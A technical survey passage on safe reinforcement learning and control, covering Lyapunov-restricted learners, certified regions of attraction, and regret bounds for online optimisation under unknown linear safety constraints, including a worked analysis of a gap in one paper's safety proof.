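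*Any-Time Regret-Guaranteed Algorithm for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2024) stresses that an algorithm satisfies the condition only if the designer builds in specific mechanisms for it. Slow change becomes even more important when the state must stay within a limit at every step. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, point out that earlier analyses were concerned with total cost, so they had to predict the covariance well only in total. Their algorithm moves its target covariance a small fraction of the way towards a new value at each step, so that the prediction, and with it the safety constraint, holds at every step.

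## A learning pendulum restricted to stabilising actions

A learner can switch freely between controllers if they all lower one common Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto (2002) built a learning system on this principle in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning algorithms have to explore, and many do so by occasionally choosing a random action.

Perkins and Barto restricted the learning algorithm's choices without changing the algorithm. The designer picks a function L that is positive everywhere outside the goal, then builds a few controllers that each lower L. The learner chooses only which of these controllers to run next, each time for a fixed period such as a second.

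### Why random choices still reach the goal

In their first theorem, Perkins and Barto show that if every available action either reaches the goal or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, the system reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is the value at the start. If L starts at 2 and every action lowers it by at least 0.05, 40 actions are enough, because L would then be zero or less, which is only possible in goal states. The bound holds however the learner chooses among these actions, so a learner that picks at random, or one with a bug that makes it prefer the worst action, still reaches the goal within the same number of steps.

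The fixed amount Δ is essential because if the decreases could get smaller and smaller, L might level off above zero and the system might never reach its goal.

A second theorem covers noise and learners that only sometimes choose a descending action. If L has an upper limit and each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ, the system eventually reaches the goal with probability one, since a long enough run of such steps must occur at some point. But the theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. If the chance is 5 per cent per step and the goal requires 40 such steps in a row, the guaranteed chance of success in any block of 40 steps is only about 10⁻⁵².

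### Swinging up with a weak motor

The main test was a simulated pendulum that starts hanging at rest and has to reach a nearly motionless upright position as fast as possible. In the simulation's units, gravity exerts a torque of up to 1 and the motor at most 0.225, so the motor can hold the pendulum only 13 degrees away from hanging. The motor therefore has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy.

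The pendulum's energy is 1 + cos θ + ω²/2, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed. It is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it is balanced upright. It changes at the rate ω·u, so the motor adds energy whenever its torque u acts in the direction of motion. Perkins and Barto therefore chose L = 2 − energy. This function is zero at every state with energy 2, not just at the upright position, so it can only be used to prove that the pendulum reaches the right energy. A frictionless pendulum with exactly that energy then rises towards upright with the motor off.

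Pushing in the direction of motion is not quite enough to guarantee a fixed Δ, because at some angles the full torque exactly balances gravity, and a pendulum that comes almost to rest there gains hardly any energy. Each of the two energy-raising controllers, which use full and half torque, therefore halves its torque near its own balance points so that the pendulum starts moving again. With this change, each adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second from any state.

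The learner had different sets of controllers in the four experiments. In the first three, the simulation switched to a nearly torque-free swing once the energy reached 2. In the fourth, the learner had to bring the pendulum all the way up and could use a standard balancing controller for the last part. Each experiment had 25 runs of 20,000 training trials, in which the learner chose at random 10 per cent of the time. A test without random choices or learning followed each training trial, and trials ended after 900 steps.

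| Controllers available | First 10 tests that succeeded | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Two energy-raising, two constant-torque | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | time limit |
| Two constant-torque | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | time limit |
| Two constant-torque, one balancing | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | time limit |

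Only the fully restricted learner reached the goal in every trial. The second learner, which had both safe and unsuitable actions available, could always have raised the energy but ran out of time in some tests. It did better in training, where its longest trial took 80.9 seconds, because the random choices it made during exploration broke up the cycles in which a fixed policy could get stuck.

After training, however, the least restricted learner was about 11 per cent faster than the fully restricted one. The pendulum gains energy slowly near each turning point, where it barely moves. A faster strategy is to push briefly against the motion, which turns the pendulum round sooner. That push lowers the energy for a moment, so the descent rule forbids it. The restricted learner was still faster than the obvious hand-written strategy of always using the full-torque controller, which took 24.8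 seconds.

These results are mostly about reliability. The only property Perkins and Barto call a safety constraint on the pendulum is that its energy never exceeds 2, which rules out dangerously fast motion. That limit came from cutting the torque at energy 2, and it also held for the third learner, which had no energy-raising controllers.

### Noise and a three-link arm

In a second problem, the pendulum was randomly disturbed, and the learner had to keep it within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. One learner had controllers that steered the energy towards 2 whenever the pendulum was outside that range. In its first ten tests, the pendulum spent an average of 287 seconds outside the range, compared with 925 seconds for a learner with only constant torques. By the last 100 tests, the averages were close, at 193 and 203 seconds respectively.

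The other two problems used a simulated arm with three joints, once without noise and once with it. The basic controller cancels the arm's natural dynamics and moves the arm to the target, and it has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto applied a rule much like a safety filter to four other controllers. The arm follows the proposed controller as long as doing so lowers the Lyapunov function fast enough, and otherwise switches to the basic controller.

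Without noise, the average cost (a mix of distance from the target and torque) in the last 100 rounds of tests was 320 for the restricted learner and 284 for an unrestricted learner that could use the same controllers. The basic controller alone had an average cost of 434. The highest cost in a single test was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it. For a real arm, this lower worst-case cost would matter far more than the 13 per cent higher average.

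The designers knew the dynamics exactly in all four problems. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a robot could then do all its learning in simulation, where a crash does no harm. The method is more useful when the dynamics are uncertain, and they suggest that a single Lyapunov function valid for a whole class of systems might work in that case.

### Learning the dynamics inside a growing region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start with a rough model of the robot and learn the model's errors from data. They do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for every state and action. For safety, they require the robot to stay in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy can still bring it back. They assume a Lyapunov function V and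 an initial policy that is stable in some small region.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce the expected cost, with a penalty where V might not fall.
2. Find the largest number c such that V provably falls under the new policy from every state where V is at most c. These states form the certified region.
3. Among the states in the region and the actions that provably keep the robot inside it, choose the pair with the most uncertain result.
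4. Drive the robot to that state, try the action, and update the model with the measurement.

Exploratory actions can raise V, which no action in the fully restricted pendulum experiment can do. For example, the single joint that holds a link upright has a certified region of 2 degrees on either side. At 1 degree, torques between −4.4 and −0.4 newton-metres lower V = x², but any torque from −6.4 to 1.6 keeps the link inside the region. The learner can try any of these because the certified policy can bring the link back afterwards. This gives the learner more varied data, but it relies on the region being correct and the certified policy working.

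As data shrink the error bars, more states pass the test and the region can grow. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), used the same idea for a fixed controller. It also showed on a simulated pendulum why a rough model is not enough by itself. A model with the wrong mass and friction gave a "safe" region that included unsafe states, whereas the learned estimate was conservative.

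### Checking between the grid points

A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid of them and demand a larger decrease at each point than stability requires. The extra margin covers the states between grid points.

Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. The margin depends on three Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input: L_V for the Lyapunov function, L_f for the dynamics and L_π for the policy. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the current V by at most L_V·τ. The policy's action can also change, by up to L_π·τ, so state and action together change by at most (1 + L_π)·τ. The dynamics turn this into a change of at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ in the next state, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V times that. The test at each grid point is therefore

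highest plausible V at the next state < V now − [L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_V]·τ

If every grid point with V at most c passes, V falls from every state in the region, including those between the points.

For the single joint with a gain of 1.4, which halves the angle at each step, the three constants are 4, 1.2 and 1.4 for angles up to 2 degrees, so the bracket comes to 15.52. With grid points every 0.02 degrees, τ is 0.01 and the required margin is about 0.155. At 1 degree, V falls by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25, which is well over the margin. At 0.4 degrees it falls by only 0.12, so the check fails even though the joint is stable there. With a grid ten times finer, the check still fails within 0.14 degrees of the vertical, because V is too small near the target to fall by the required margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this central region by assuming that the initial policy is stable there.

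The model's error bar makes the test stricter. If the model predicts the next angle only to within 0.1 degrees, the highest plausible V rises by up to 0.4, and the test fails everywhere within 0.86 degrees. At 2 degrees, the test would still pass with an error bar of up to 0.71 degrees. However, error bars usually widen away from the data, which limits how far the region can extend.

The number of grid points is the larger problem. At the same spacing, a grid needs 201 points for one state variable, about 40,000 for two and 66 trillion for six. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the robot can keep using any certified policy, so it doesn't need a new one in real time. They suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems.

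They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true one and no exploratory action leaves the true region. An idealised version of the algorithm is also guaranteed to explore nearly as much as any safe method with the same knowledge could, but the practical version lacks this second guarantee.

In the experiment, a neural network controlled a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one but still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. But to speed up learning, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the error bars at a narrower width than the theory requires. The decrease in V then holds with high probability at each state separately, which is weaker than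 the theorem's guarantee for all states at once.

### A Lyapunov function for a budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same mathematical tool for a different constraint. They work with constrained Markov decision processes, where only the expected total cost has to stay within a budget. Their function L(x) is an upper limit on the expected cost still to come from state x. At the start it must be no larger than the budget, and at every state the policy must satisfy

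cost now + expected L at the next state ≤ L now

Summing these inequalities over a run shows that the expected total is at most the starting value of L, which is within the budget. The constraint on the whole run becomes a linear constraint on the action probabilities at each state.

The method builds L from a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Suppose a delivery robot following its baseline hits one obstacle per 100-step run on average, and the budget is five collisions per run. The simplest version spreads the four spare collisions evenly over the run, so at each step the new policy can add up to 0.04 expected collisions to the baseline's. The new policy then becomes the next baseline.

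The budget limits only an average, so this method does not keep a robot near a target or make each action safe. In tests by Chow and colleagues, a simulated robot crossed a 25-by-25 grid and could drive through obstacles at a cost of 1 each. One of their planning algorithms stayed within the budget at every obstacle density, but a standard penalty method began to exceed it as obstacles became more common. When the learning algorithms started from a random policy, they first had to find a policy that met the budget, and every update after that stayed within it.

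In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extended the method to continuous actions such as motor torques and tested it on simulated robots and a real Fetch robot navigating indoors. They claim only "near-constraint satisfaction" there, because the neural networks' estimates of the costs can be wrong.

### Who supplies the Lyapunov function?

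The main objection to stability-based action sets is that someone must first find a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto concede that this may not be easy, and *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) calls it one of the approach's major shortcomings. Chow and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their function from a baseline policy, but it certifies that a policy stays within a budget, not that the system is stable.

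For some robots, the candidate can be a physical quantity, as energy was for the pendulum. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a quantity from reinforcement learning, the total future cost of following a policy. If every state away from the target has a positive cost, this total falls at each step by the cost of that step. In practice a computer only approximates the total, so the decrease still needs checking.

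A third option is to train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained one to match the shape of the largest safe region of a simulated pendulum under a given controller. A quadratic function can only certify ellipses, and a true region of attraction can have a very different shape. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised learning the function and the controller together. In their method, a second program searches for states where the supposed Lyapunov function doesn't fall, and training continues on these counterexamples until the search proves that none remain.

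Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, represented V with networks built to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so they only had to verify that V decreases. They first trained the controller to imitate a standard linear one, since training from a random start often failed. To verify the result, they divided the states into boxes and computed an upper limit on the change in V over each box. If the limit is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. They then extended the verified area outwards without retraining.

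On an inverted pendulum, the certified area averaged 132 (in radians times radians per second) with the best type of network, compared with 60 for a quadratic function, the simplest hand-made option. After the extension, the areas were 821 and 324. The network did not always do better. On a vehicle that follows a circular path, its area was slightly larger before the extension (13.6 compared with 12.1), but afterwards the quadratic function's area was more than twice as large (55.8 compared with 24.2).

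The pendulum was also an easy case because its motor could deliver about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, while the motor in Perkins and Barto's experiments could deliver less than a quarter of that maximum. Both of the newer test systems have only two state variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also left out a small area around the target, where the decrease is too slight to verify numerically, so they do not prove asymptotic stability.

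Other researchers have recently sought larger regions or weaker assumptions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that derives verified functions from the equations of optimal control, and a newer method by Li and colleagues that certifies a larger part of the true region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires V to decrease for every disturbance within given bounds, which makes training and verification harder.

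Most of these methods need a model of the robot, because a proof that V falls depends on predicting the next state accurately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first estimates the dynamics from recorded data, then trains and verifies the controller and Lyapunov function together. The designer no longer has to supply a Lyapunov function, but must supply a list of basis functions, such as sines and products of the state variables, that can express the robot's true dynamics.

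## Online learning when the safe set is unknown

Chaudhary and Kalathil's method does not need a model of the robot. The learner starts with one action known to be safe, and after each step it receives a noisy measurement of how close its action came to each limit. But the method does not account for the robot's state. It assumes that the safe set is the same at every step and that an action has no effect on later steps.

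The setting is online convex optimisation. At each step t, the learner picks an action x_t, a list of d numbers. It then incurs a loss f_t(x_t) and observes the slope of f_t at x_t. The loss functions can change in any way from step to step, but each must be convex, like a bowl or a tilted plane. This means that a straight line between two points on the function's graph never runs below the graph.

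The regret after T steps is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single safe action in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step tends to zero. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich showed that a simple method achieves regret of order √T when the learner knows the set of allowed actions. The learner takes a small step in the direction that reduces the latest loss fastest, and if this takes it outside the set, it moves to the nearest point in the set.

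Chaudhary and Kalathil study a learner that does not know its safe set. The safe actions satisfy Ax ≤ b, where each row a_i of the matrix A gives one limit, a_i·x ≤ b_i. The learner knows b but not A, and after each action x_t it observes y_t = Ax_t + w_t, where w_t is random noise with mean zero. It also knows a baseline action x^s and its constraint values b^s = Ax^s, all of which are below the limits. The smallest difference b_i − b_i^s is the safety gap Δ^s. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that such a baseline usually exists because the real system already runs on it, and the operating records supply b^s.

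### Exploring, estimating and optimising

Their algorithm is called SO-PGD, for safe online projected gradient descent. It spends the first T₀ steps exploring close to the baseline:

x_t = (1 − γ)x^s + γζ_t

Here ζ_t is a random vector with mean zero and length at most 1, and γ controls the size of the perturbation. Playing the unperturbed baseline would be safe, but the learner would learn too little from it. If the baseline is (1, 0), the learner can find out from the readings how the first coordinate affects each limit, but learns nothing about the effect of the second.

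The learner then estimates each row of A by regularised least squares, which finds the coefficients that best fit the readings, with a small penalty λ on large coefficients. Around each estimate â_i it draws a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all rows a that satisfy

√((a − â_i)ᵀV(a − â_i)) ≤ β, with V = λI + the sum of all x_t x_tᵀ

The matrix V records how often the learner has tried each direction. The radius β depends on the size R of the noise, the number m of limits, and known bounds L on the length of an action and L_A on the length of a row:

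β = R·√(d·log((1 + T₀L²/λ)·m/δ)) + √λ·L_A

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true row lies in its ellipsoid. Suppose the learner has played (1, 0) a hundred times, with λ = 1 and β = 1. The ellipsoid then extends about 0.1 on either side of the estimate in the first coordinate and 1 in the second.

An action belongs to the estimated safe decision set if it respects the limits for every row in the ellipsoids. That is an infinite list of conditions, but the worst row in an ellipsoid raises the constraint value by exactly β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), so a single inequality per limit is enough:

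â_i·x + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ b_i

The added margin is small in directions that the learner has explored well and large elsewhere. For the remaining steps, the learner runs Zinkevich's method inside this set:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η∇f_t(x_t))

Here Π means moving to the nearest point of the estimated set, ∇f_t is the slope of the cost, and the step size η is 2L/(G√T), where G is the steepest slope any cost can have.

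### Why the best estimate is not safe enough

Suppose the action is a single number x and the true limit is 0.5x ≤ 1, so every action up to 2 is safe. After exploring, the learner estimates the coefficient as 0.48. If it used this estimate as the true value, it would allow actions up to 1/0.48, or about 2.08. At 2.08 the true constraint value is 1.04, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the action is unsafe.

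If the error bound is 0.1, the coefficient could be as large as 0.58, so the learner allows only actions up to 1/0.58, or 1.72. The true constraint value at 1.72 is 0.86, so the action is safe, but if the best action is 2, the learner stops 0.28 short of it. Four times as many readings would roughly halve the error bound, and with the same estimate, the limit would rise to 1/0.53, or 1.89.

An unbiased estimate is too low about half the time. With four limits and independent errors, at least one estimate is too low about 94 per cent of the time. Optimisation makes this worse because the action with the lowest loss often lies on a limit, so gradient descent pushes the action to where the estimate is wrong.

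### Where the T^(2/3) comes from

Chaudhary and Kalathil divide the regret into the costs of exploration, optimisation and caution.

The learner ignores losses while exploring. Two actions are at most 2L apart, and the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so exploration adds at most 2LG of excess loss per step, or 2LG·T₀ in total. Gradient descent inside the estimated set then adds at most 2LG√T compared with the best action in that set.

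Caution can add to the learner's loss because the estimated set may not contain the best safe action. Errors in the readings average out, so the ellipsoids shrink in proportion to 1/√T₀, and so does the distance from the best safe action to the estimated set. The learner can lose G times that distance at every remaining step, so the total loss from caution can grow in proportion to T/√T₀.

Longer exploration therefore costs more at the start and less later. Leaving out the constants, the trade-off for a million steps is as follows.

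| Exploration steps T₀ | Cost of exploration | Cost of caution, T/√T₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 3,200 |

The two regret terms balance when T₀ = T/√T₀, which gives T₀ = T^(2/3). The regret then grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so by this crude measure, not knowing the safe set makes the regret ten times as large.

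The constants can matter as much as the rate. The regret added by caution is inversely proportional to γ, which Chaudhary and Kalathil set to Δ^s/L_A, so halving the baseline's safety gap Δ^s doubles this regret. Their bound also applies only if T is at least (√8·β·L/(γσΔ^s))³, where σ² is the variance of ζ_t in each direction. Halving the gap multiplies that minimum by about 64. Choosing a baseline far from every limit therefore helps learning as well as safety.

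The theorem states that safety and the regret bound hold together with probability 1 − δ. The proof supports 1 − δ for safety but only 1 − 2δ for the regret bound, because that bound also requires the random exploration to cover every direction well enough.

### A million steps in a box

In their main simulation, Chaudhary and Kalathil used a two-dimensional action and a square safe set, with each coordinate between −3 and 3. The run lasted a million steps, of which 10,000 were exploration. They used two types of cost function, a tilted plane whose steepness changed at random and a bowl whose lowest point moved at random.

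All the exploratory actions and all the later actions that were plotted stayed inside the square. The set built from the plain least-squares estimate extended about 0.03 beyond one corner of the square, so a learner that used it could have chosen an unsafe action. Averaged over six runs, the regret divided by t^(2/3) settled at about 20 for the planes and 4 for the bowls. After a million steps, the total regret would be about 200,000 for the planes and 40,000 for the bowls, or 0.2 and 0.04 per step.

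In the simulation, the learner picks points in a square, with no robot or dynamics. Two additional tests, one with a triangular safe set and one that schedules five servers in New York using real electricity prices, also have no dynamics. The experiments therefore support the claims about regret and constraint satisfaction, but they do not test closed-loop stability.

### A gap in the proof of safe exploration

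The safety of the exploration stage depends on Lemma 1, according to which every exploratory action is safe if γ = Δ^s/L_A. The lemma can fail when the baseline has a negative constraint value.

Suppose a single constraint has a limit of 1, the baseline's value is −5 and L_A = 10. The safety gap is then 6, so the lemma gives γ = 0.6. The baseline has weight 0.4 and contributes 0.4 × (−5) = −2, while the random vector can contribute as much as 0.6 × 10 = 6. The constraint value can therefore reach 4, which exceeds the limit of 1.

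The error is in the last step of the proof. Safety requires γ(L_A − b_i^s) ≤ b_i − b_i^s for every limit. Chaudhary and Kalathil replace this with γL_A ≤ Δ^s, which is enough only if b_i^s is zero or positive. Their formula shrinks the baseline towards zero before it adds the perturbation, and shrinking a negative baseline value already uses up part of the gap.

Stability constraints can easily have this problem. For the motor joint that holds a link upright, the gains k that shrink the angle to at most 0.9 of its size run from 0.6 to 4.2. In the form Ax ≤ b, the lower limit becomes −0.5k ≤ −0.3. A baseline gain of 1.4 has a constraint value of −0.7, so the gap to the limit is 0.4. With L_A = 0.5, the lemma gives γ = 0.8, and the exploratory gains range from −0.52 to 1.08. At a gain of −0.52, the motor pushes the link in the direction it is already falling, and the angle grows by 46 per cent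 per step.

The version that Chaudhary and Kalathil published at the AAAI conference in 2022 does not correct the error. It has the same value of γ and refers readers to the online supplement for the proof. The simulation on the square could not have exposed the error, because every row of A has length 1 and every limit is 3, so a mixture of a safe baseline and a vector of length at most 1 is always safe.

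The repair is simple: leave the baseline whole and add the perturbation to it.

x_t = x^s + γζ_t

With the same γ, the constraint value in the first example is at most −5 + 6 = 1, which is just within the limit, and the joint's exploratory gains, which run from 0.6 to 2.2, are all safe. This form follows from shifting the coordinates so that the baseline lies at the origin. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) mention this shift in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, but they do not mention the error. An engineer can also keep the original formula and reduce γ to the smallest value of (b_i − b_i^s)/(L_A − b_i^s) over all limits, which is 0.4 in the first example. Neither repair changes the T^(2/3) rate, because the regret analysis requires only some fixed amount of variation in every direction.

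### When the best action is away from the limit

The rate T^(2/3) had already appeared in a related problem. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a learner whose expected cost is a fixed linear function of its action x, with unknown coefficients μ. As in other bandit problems, the learner sees only the noisy cost of the action it took. The action must also satisfy the safety constraint μᵀBx ≤ c, which depends on the same unknown coefficients. B and c are known, but the learner never observes the value of μᵀBx.

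Amani and colleagues use "safe decision set" to mean the estimated set, which contains the actions the learner can prove safe at a given round, rather than the true set, which the learner cannot observe. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first explores at random among actions that are safe for any μ of plausible size. After this phase, it updates the confidence ellipsoid and the estimated set every round and picks the action in the estimated set with the lowest plausible cost. SO-PGD computes its set once and uses no later readings.

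Their regret bound depends on Δ, the difference between the limit c and the constraint value of the best safe action. If Δ is positive and known, an exploration stage that grows only logarithmically with T is enough, and the regret grows like √T. If Δ is zero or unknown, the bound grows like T^(2/3).

The one-dimensional example shows why Δ matters. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5, the limit is 1, and the best action is 1.5. Once the error bound is about 0.083, the estimated set is certain to contain the best action, because the set still includes 1.5 even if the estimate is too high by that much. From then on, caution no longer worsens performance. If the best action is 1.9, the error bound must shrink to about 0.013, which takes about 40 times as many readings. If the best action is exactly 2, no finite number of readings is enough.

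Amani and colleagues also tested a variant that estimates Δ during exploration and stops exploring once it has done enough. It did better than the cautious version in their simulation, but they give no separate regret bound for it. Chaudhary and Kalathil do not think assuming a known Δ is meaningful when costs change arbitrarily, because the best action is unknown until the run ends. The assumption would also suit many robots poorly, because the fastest or most efficient motion often uses all the torque or speed that the limits allow.

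### Optimism about the set, caution about the action

A learner can reach √T without knowing Δ if it explores and optimises at the same time. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) does this with two estimated sets. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe for every plausible constraint, as in SO-PGD. The optimistic set contains the actions that are safe for at least one plausible constraint, so it is larger than the true set. In the one-dimensional example, the coefficient lies between 0.38 and 0.58, so the pessimistic limit is 1.72 and the optimistic limit is 2.63.

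In each round, their algorithm, ROFUL, finds the most promising action in the optimistic set, then shrinks it towards zero, keeping its direction, until it lies in the pessimistic set.

Suppose a learner can move in one of two directions, with the same reward per unit of distance. It can prove that it is safe to go 1.9 units in the first direction. In the second it can prove only 1 unit, but the true limit might be as high as 3. A learner that compares proven limits always chooses the first direction, so it never learns more about the second. An optimistic learner chooses the second because of its higher possible limit, but goes only the proven 1 unit and takes a reading to tighten the estimate. It repeats this until it has either proved a limit above 1.9 or ruled one out. It shrinks the action, rather than moving it to the nearest safe point, so that the reading provides information about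 the direction being tested.

Under this scheme, the loss from caution shrinks throughout the run. If the uncertainty about the chosen direction after t readings is about 1/√t, the total over T steps is about 2√T, or 2,000 for a million steps. With many directions, the uncertainty falls less smoothly, but a standard result, the elliptical potential lemma, bounds its sum over all the actions played. The regret is therefore of order d√T, apart from logarithmic factors, whether or not the best action lies on the limit. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, other researchers had already reached √T rates in this setting in 2021, with algorithms that choose only from the pessimistic set and compensate by exaggerating the possible rewards by a fixed factor.

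These results do not quite settle whether T^(2/3) can be improved when Δ is zero, which Amani and colleagues left open. ROFUL receives a noisy reading of the constraint after each action, whereas the learner in the 2019 problem has to infer the constraint from the costs.

Chaudhary and Kalathil called it "an exciting open question" whether a better rate is possible without further assumptions. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh answered this question for changing convex costs with an algorithm called OSOCO, which also chooses an optimistic action and shrinks it until it is provably safe. OSOCO needs the same assumptions as SO-PGD, keeps every action safe with high probability, and has regret of order d√T.

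An online learning algorithm for changing costs needs a fixed set of actions to compare, but the optimistic set changes with every reading. OSOCO therefore freezes both sets until the determinant of V, a measure of all the information collected so far, has doubled, then restarts with new ones. With d-dimensional actions, it restarts at most about 2d·log T times in T steps, or about 55 times in a million steps when d = 2.

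The optimistic set is also not convex in general, so projected gradient descent doesn't work in it. The basic version of OSOCO uses slower randomised methods. A faster version covers a slightly larger optimistic set with 2d convex pieces, runs gradient descent in each, and chooses between them according to their past losses. Its regret is of order d^(3/2)·√T.

| Algorithm | Costs | Growth of regret with T |
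|---|---|---|
| SO-PGD | changing, convex | T^(2/3) |
| Safe-LUCB, known positive Δ | fixed, linear | √T |
| Safe-LUCB, otherwise | fixed, linear | T^(2/3) |
| ROFUL | fixed, linear | √T |
| OSOCO | changing, convex | √T |

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T for arbitrary convex costs, even if it knows the safe set. Suppose the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and a fair coin decides at each step whether the cost of action x is x or −x. Every learner has an expected total cost of zero, because it cannot predict the coin. But heads and tails rarely come up equally often, so whichever end point turns out better has an expected total cost of about −0.8√T, which makes the expected regret about 0.8√T. Amani and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds rule out a better rate for linear bandits too.

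In terms of T alone, then, an unknown linear safe set costs at most logarithmic factors. What remains is a larger constant. The part of OSOCO's bound due to caution is

(4DG/b_min)·β·√(3dT·log T)

where D/2 is the largest length of an action and b_min is the baseline's safety gap after the shift of coordinates. Halving the gap doubles this cost, and the factors d and β also make the bound much larger than √T in practice.

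Hutchinson and colleagues compared OSOCO with SO-PGD and a method that allows violations during learning. They ran 30 trials on a small simulated problem, again without a robot. The method that allows violations had the lowest regret but substantial violations. OSOCO had the next lowest regret and, when the constraint was fixed, no violations.

### Can a fixed polytope represent stability?

A bounded set of the form Ax ≤ b is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a box. Chaudhary and Kalathil never write closed-loop stability in this form. How well stability fits the form depends on the robot and on what counts as an action.

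It fits the single motor joint exactly. If the controller multiplies the angle by 1.2 − 0.5k at each step, the limits on k are linear, and the unknown strength of the motor, 0.5, is the coefficient to be learned. If the 1.2 is also unknown, the engineer can add a coordinate to the action that always equals 1 and learn its coefficient too. The readings are harder to obtain than the theory assumes, because the learner must work out the factor by dividing the next angle by the current one. If knocks shift the link by up to 0.1 degrees, the factor is accurate to 0.05 when the link leans by 2 degrees, but only to 0.5 when it leans by 0.2. The limits on k are therefore harder to learn when the joint is well controlled, since the link then leans very little.

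The form also fits a joint with inertia. Let its acceleration equal the torque u = −k₁θ − k₂ω, where θ is the angle and ω the speed, and let the controller update the torque every 0.1 s. A linear loop with two state variables is asymptotically stable exactly when the determinant of its matrix is below 1 and the size of its trace is below 1 plus the determinant. For this joint, these conditions reduce to

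k₁ > 0, k₂ < 20 and k₁ < 20·k₂

The stabilising gains form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 20) and (400, 20). The angle at (400, 20) is less than 3 degrees, and a safety margin keeps a cautious learner farther from a narrow corner than from a wide one. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, define the sharpness of a set as the greatest distance from any of its points to the smaller set that remains after adding a safety margin. If uncertainty moves each side of this triangle inwards by 0.1, the corner at (400, 20) moves by about 4, while a right-angled corner would move by only 0.14. This loss matters only if the best gains lie near the sharp corner, but with linear costs the best action is usually at a corner.

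With three or more state variables, the boundary is generally curved, because at least one of the stability conditions contains products of gains. The set may also be non-convex, whereas a polytope is always convex. An engineer can at best fit a polytope inside the true set, around a controller that already works, and give up the stabilising gains outside it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2025) does not require linear constraints and allows arbitrary action sets and losses. It uses a robot carrying an unknown weight as an example of an unknown constraint.

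SO-PGD can change its action at every step, and this switching can cause instability even when the polytope is exact. For example, alternating between the gains (200, 15) and (1, 1) in the triangle makes the error grow by a factor of about 2.1 every two steps.

An engineer can avoid this by running each choice of gains for a whole trial and resetting the robot between trials. Each trial then counts as one step of the algorithm, so a million steps would take a million trials. Alternatively, the engineer can fit the polytope inside the smaller set of gains that all lower a common Lyapunov function.

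If the action is a torque rather than a gain, the safe torques depend on the angle, so a fixed polytope does not describe them even for the single upright joint. A learner would have to estimate how the torque limits change with the state.

The definition of regret has a similar weakness because it counts only the loss at each step, as if earlier actions did not affect the robot's state. On a real joint, a poor torque now leaves a larger angle to correct later. To compare a learner fairly with the best safe controller, regret must therefore account for the states each would have reached, which requires a model of the dynamics or a way to learn one.

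## Learning to control an unknown linear system within its limits

In a system with dynamics, each action affects which actions are safe at the next step. Suppose a motor joint holds a link upright, and the link's next angle is 1.2x + 0.5u plus a random disturbance of up to 0.1 degrees in either direction, where x is the current angle in degrees and u is the torque in newton-metres. The motor delivers at most 1 newton-metre in either direction, and the link must stay within 2 degrees of the vertical. At 1.5 degrees, every torque from −1 to 0.2 is safe. If the controller picks 0.2, the link can reach 2 degrees, where the only safe torque is −1. If it picks −1, the link ends the step at 1.4 degrees or less, and every torque from −1 to 0.44 is then safe.

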